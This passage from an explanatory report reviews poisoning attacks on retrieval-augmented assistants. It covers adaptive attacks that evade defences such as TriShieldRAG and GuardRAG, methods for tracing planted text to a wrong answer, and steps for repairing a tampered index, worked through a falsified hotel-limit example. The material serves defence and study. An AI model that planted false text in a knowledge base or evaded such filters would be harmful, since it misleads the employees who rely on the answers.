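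In a later test, He asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Of the answers it rated 5, 91.4% were correct on the clean index and 61.6% on the index with planted passages. With the planted passages, the ratings no longer distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than chance. A building inspector who checked only the answers that sounded doubtful would miss many of the errors.

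### Measuring a defence

The attack success rate counts only answers that give the attacker's value, so an assistant that refuses every question gets the best possible score, 0%. He argues that researchers should also report refusals and accuracy on clean questions. With all three layers on, He's assistant had an attack success rate of 0% but answered 16.7% of the targeted questions correctly, compared with 42.1% with no defence.

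Accuracy among answered questions can mislead in the same way. It was 81.8% for the full defence because the assistant had answered only a fifth of the targeted questions. A refusal still does less harm than a wrong width for an escape stair, so a company may accept losing some correct answers, but it needs to know how many. Zhao and colleagues help by reporting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

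Results also depend on how a study scores responses. Like Zou and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues count any response that contains the false answer as a successful attack, and they count any response that contains the correct answer as accurate. In one of their tests GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 13% and an accuracy of 99%, so some responses must have counted as both.

The strict rule that He uses to score attacks can miss successful ones. In three cases, a planted fake amendment notice changed one value, such as a stair width from 800 to 900 millimetres. All 18 answers presented the false value as current, but none counted as a successful attack because they still mentioned the original value, usually as superseded. The scoring program marked many of them correct, although a builder would have used the false figure. For questions about rules that change, scoring also has to check which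 value the answer presents as in force.

All these measurements depend on the attack the researchers chose. TriShieldRAG reduced the success of the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%, almost entirely through its first layer. Mohanty and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how that layer worked and adapted to it. The layer blocked none of the 500 planted documents, and attack success was 62% with TriShieldRAG and 56% without it. On HotpotQA the two rates were almost equal.

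GuardRAG was more effective, though attackers who designed their texts to evade its clustering still succeeded for 23% of questions, compared with 77% when the assistant had no defence. On the same dataset and model, the ordinary attack succeeded against GuardRAG for only 6% of questions, so a company relying on that figure would have underestimated its risk from a tailored attack almost fourfold.

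Mohanty and colleagues point to the same pattern in older research on image classifiers and other machine-learning systems, where many published defences failed once somebody designed an attack for them. Failure to find a successful adaptive attack can also be weak evidence that a defence works. In the test by He, adaptive attacks gained nothing against the full defence, but the manifest filter had removed every planted chunk regardless of its content, so the test couldn't show whether the other layers would have resisted.

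## Tracing a wrong answer to its source and restoring the index

When false text gets past every defence, the company has to find it, undo the change and work out who received wrong answers. How much of this the company can do depends on what the assistant recorded before anyone noticed the problem.

### What the log has to contain

For each answer, an investigator needs a log of the question, the retrieved chunks, the exact prompt and the answer itself. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes such a log, which lists the retrieved chunks with their identifiers and marks those that went into the prompt. It also records where each chunk starts and ends in the prompt, so an investigator can trace a suspicious phrase back to its chunk.

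The log should record the chunk's version or a digest of its text along with its identifier, because the travel policy keeps its identifier when somebody changes 140 to 410. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that takes in new documents continuously and attaches to every embedding the document's source and version, the ingestion batch and the encoder version. The batch number is especially useful after accidents, since a faulty script tends to damage everything it processes in one run.

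*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) distinguishes between looking up the stored passages behind an old answer and rerunning the retrieval to see whether it selects the same ones. Rerunning it requires the old documents, index, encoder and settings. The paper proposes tests of both but reports no completed results. Stored passages are enough to prove that an employee's prompt contained the figure 410. To learn what the assistant would have retrieved without the edit, the company has to rerun the retrieval.

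Such logs contain employees' questions, some of them about sick pay or grievances, so a company may want to delete them after a few months. If it does, it can't trace answers older than that.

### From a complaint to an edit

Suppose an employee comes back from Lisbon with a hotel bill of 390 euros a night. The finance department rejects the claim because the limit is 140, and the employee shows them that the assistant gave the limit as 410. The investigator finds that answer in the log and reads the prompt. The policy chunk in the prompt contained 410, so the error came from the retrieved text. If the chunk had contained 140, the model would have misread a sound document.

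The investigator next opens the source file and finds that it also contains 410. If it had contained 140, that could have meant that somebody had edited the index directly or had corrected the file without running ingestion again. The file's version history shows that the change was made from the personnel officer's account on 3 March. Login records place that session in a country the officer has never visited, so a thief probably used the account.

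To find the other affected answers, the investigator searches the log for every prompt that contained the altered chunk. Some of these answers will be correct because the employees were asking about train fares, which the same paragraph covers. The search also misses some wrong answers, because the cache may have returned 410 without retrieving any chunks, and the new-staff guide that copied the figure has its own identifier. An edit can also push a useful passage out of the prompt. The company can find those cases by rerunning the logged questions against a clean index and comparing the retrieved chunks. There should be few of them here, because changing one number hardly moves the embedding.

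### Tracing methods that start from a wrong answer

Reading the prompt works well when it has three chunks and one contains the wrong figure. It is slower with twenty long chunks. It also misses planted texts that ranked just below the top k, which would replace any that the company removes.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for finding the texts behind a wrong answer. Given a question and the wrong answer a user reported, a language model judges whether each retrieved text encourages that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. RAGForensics removes the texts that do and retrieves again, repeating until it has k texts that don't encourage the answer. In tests with three attacks on three datasets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly.

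If the assistant gives the same wrong answer after the removal, the researchers attribute it to the model itself. RAGForensics can't trace untargeted attacks, which cause random wrong answers.

Since the judging model doesn't check whether a document is true, RAGForensics should also find a clerk's typing error. But if an employee reports the correct limit of 140 as a mistake, RAGForensics will mark the genuine policy for removal. Removing an edited policy also doesn't restore the original limit of 140.

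In a later paper, largely the same researchers report that RAGForensics fails when attackers disguise the link between a planted text and the answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, propose RAGOrigin instead. It ranks all texts by similarity to the question and gives the model one group of k at a time, stopping when half of the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen candidates. Each candidate's score is the average of three standardised measures:

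responsibility = (similarity to the question + how well the text predicts the question + how well it predicts the wrong answer) ÷ 3.

A clustering program then splits the candidates into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Two of the three measures give higher scores to texts that closely match the question, which helps identify planted texts. An edited policy matches the question no better than it did before the edit, so only the last measure would identify it.

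Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, tries to identify the exact characters that caused the wrong answer. It masks part of the logged prompt, reruns the model and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It first masks the text of the wrong answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains it. If that fails, it masks whole chunks, then sentences, then phrases, and finally shortens the best phrase by repeated halving. In the hotel case, the first try, masking "410" in the policy, would probably be enough.

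The researchers used F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the marked characters matched the planted ones. RAGCharacter averaged 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO, depending on the attack. RAGForensics scored at most 0.14 on Natural Questions, mainly because it marks whole chunks. When the researchers adapted it to mark phrases, it scored much higher but still below RAGCharacter.

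Cui and Liu acknowledge that the method has an advantage when the false answer appears word for word in the text. They also haven't tested whether removing the marked characters still works after the company rebuilds the index.

### When nobody has noticed an error

All three methods need somebody to flag an answer, but an employee who books a room for 130 euros has no reason to question a limit of 410 euros.

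*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, to detect poisoned answers. It records them as the model processes the end of the prompt, and a small neural network compares them with labelled examples from correct and poisoned answers. With five older models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones.

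RevPRAG flags an answer but does not identify the document that caused it. The tests used public questions, so the activations may partly reflect a conflict between the false text and what the model learned in training. If so, RevPRAG would do worse on private facts such as the hotel limit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, search the retrieved passages before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, calculates how strongly each word or word fragment in a passage affects the probability that the model writes "Yes, the answer is:". For a fragment with embedding x and that phrase y, the influence is the size of the gradient,

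‖∇ₓ log P(y | passage)‖.

TRACE keeps the most influential phrases from each passage and looks for any that recur in several passages. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across passages. The phrases it finds often include the attacker's answer.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. In a small test of 17 questions where several honest passages agreed, the false-alarm rate was 39%. TRACE detects agreement without judging whether the passages are right. Chen and colleagues say a single poisoned document is outside its validated scope, so the edited travel policy is too.

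In a comparison, TRACE caught 95% to 100% of attacks, while RAGForensics caught 85% to 99% and took longer. But the comparison used TRACE's most sensitive settings and left out false alarms.

| Method | Needs a reported wrong answer | Access to a model | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Yes | Ordinary queries | Texts that support the answer |
| RAGOrigin | Yes | Ordinary queries, plus probabilities from a second model | Texts most likely to have caused the answer |
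| RAGCharacter | Yes, with the logged prompt | Ordinary queries | The characters responsible |
| RevPRAG | No | Activations, plus labelled examples | Suspicious answers |
| TRACE | No | Gradients | Suspicious sets of passages, often with the false answer |

Chen and colleagues warn that false alarms will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 questions retrieve poisoned text. At the balanced rates, TRACE would catch about 9 of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. Tan and colleagues claim roughly 98% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate for RevPRAG, but even at those rates, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

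A company with a few hundred important facts may find it more useful to keep a list of questions with approved answers and test the assistant on them after every ingestion. This would catch the change from 140 to 410 the same night, but not errors in facts that aren't on the list.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues limit unnoticed damage by automatically hiding new text whose checks haven't finished by a deadline. When the checking program fell behind in their tests, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. The deadline also hid some clean text temporarily, and it doesn't help if the checker approves a false page.

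### Stopping the damage and choosing a snapshot

Once the company has confirmed a false edit, it should pause ingestion, connectors and direct database changes, and revoke any stolen password or key. Otherwise the attacker can repeat the edit during the repair. The company should then hide the affected chunks from the retriever. Xu, Zhou and colleagues do this quickly by changing a flag that the search service checks, and they delete the embeddings later. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also recommends quarantining suspect material and recording its source and what used it before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

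How much to hide depends on the evidence. Xu, Zhou and colleagues advise hiding everything from a source if somebody stole its login, a whole batch if one import looks suspect, and a single item only if the damage is clearly confined to it. Hiding too much removes correct pages. Hiding just the travel policy still moves the Lisbon page into first place, so the assistant should perhaps refuse hotel questions until the repair is finished.

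The company next needs a snapshot from before the edit, which may be much older than the complaint. Suppose the complaint arrives on 20 May, eleven weeks after the edit. At 40 changed documents per working day, restoring the whole snapshot from 2 March would discard about 2,200 changes, nearly all legitimate. It is better to use the snapshot as a reference and restore only the damaged documents.

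An attacker may also try to destroy the snapshots. The recovery test design in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) includes this case and compares backups under a protected account with backups that the attacked account can reach.

### Comparing versions and rebuilding the index

A program can compare digests and list every document that has changed since the snapshot, but people have to decide which changes were wrong. Reviewing 2,200 changes at five minutes each would take about 183 hours. Reviewers can start with the stolen account's other edits, other documents from the same ingestion batch, and other pages about hotels.

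Clean-up software can do only part of this sorting. *memorywire* (2026) describes a tool that deletes entries from untrusted sources in AI agents' stored memories and can preview or reverse the deletions. For entries from trusted sources, its default check looks for text that resembles instructions, so it would probably leave a false hotel limit in place.

After restoring the travel policy, the company must extract, split and embed it again, using the same encoder as the rest of the index. Putting the old file back doesn't guarantee this. For example, the file may regain its old modification date, and an ingestion program that looks only for newer files will skip it. Restoring files also doesn't undo direct edits to the index, and extra pages can remain there after somebody deletes their source files, as happened with Ask Astro.

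The company should next clean up the summaries, knowledge-graph descriptions and saved reports that drew on the false page. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* measures a rollback against all the affected copies investigators have discovered, not just the first item reported. Undiscovered copies remain. If the system doesn't record which documents contributed to a description, as in LightRAG, rebuilding the whole graph is safest. The company should clear cached answers after this work, because a cache cleared earlier can refill with answers from the old summaries.

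Restoring a backup can also bring back the false text. Xu, Zhou and colleagues point out that snapshots may still contain embeddings that were hidden in or deleted from the live index. They recommend keeping a list of revoked items for as long as any such copy exists and applying it at every restore.

### Testing the repair and telling people

Before reopening the assistant, the company should ask it the original question, several rewordings and some unrelated questions with known answers. The testers need to read the retrieved chunks as well as the answers, because the assistant might correctly answer 140 from the expenses FAQ while the false policy is still in the index.

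*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback should be a tested procedure rather than an informal instruction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the related field of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

The company then uses its list of affected answers to notify the people who received them. Each notice should include the false figure, the dates and the correction, because an employee may have passed the figure on or used it in a budget. Software can't undo some consequences. The hotel in Lisbon has already charged 390 euros a night, and somebody has to decide who pays the difference.

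### When the edit is older than every snapshot

If the company keeps snapshots for only 30 days, every copy it has on 20 May contains 410. Restoring any of them would bring back the same false policy, with a new modification date that makes it look recently checked.

*MoM* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem with an agent's memory. The agent stored a fact, an erroneous update replaced it, and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original. Rollback recovered the original in all 140 cases when the system kept earlier versions, and in none when it didn't. Another memory system kept the original every time but never recovered it, because it had no operation for making an old version current again.

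A company without a clean version has to work out the correct limit from other evidence, such as a printed handbook, an old announcement or expense claims that the finance department approved before March. The policy page it writes from that evidence is new and needs the same review as any other edit. If nobody can tell when the tampering began, the company can't trust a snapshot just because it is old.

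### How this compares with retraining a model

Deleting a false document doesn't change a model already trained on it, because the document's influence is spread through the model's parameters and usually can't be undone by resetting one of them. Zhang, Xin and colleagues note that conventional methods for tracing poisoned training data measure each example's effect on those parameters, which customers of a commercial model can't inspect. To remove the influence, the developer must retrain the model on clean data or return to a version saved before it was trained on the false text. Retraining a large model can take weeks or months.

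A knowledge base is much quicker to repair than a model trained on poisoned data. At the laptop speeds mentioned earlier, embedding all 15,000 chunks again takes less than an hour. Most of the time goes into deciding which text is correct, which the owner of a poisoned training set also has to do. There seems to be no published account of a company carrying out the whole repair after a real attack, so its total cost is unknown.

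A wrong answer can also require both repairs. If the company had fine-tuned its own model on the staff handbook in April, the model might still answer 410 after every document in the index was correct.
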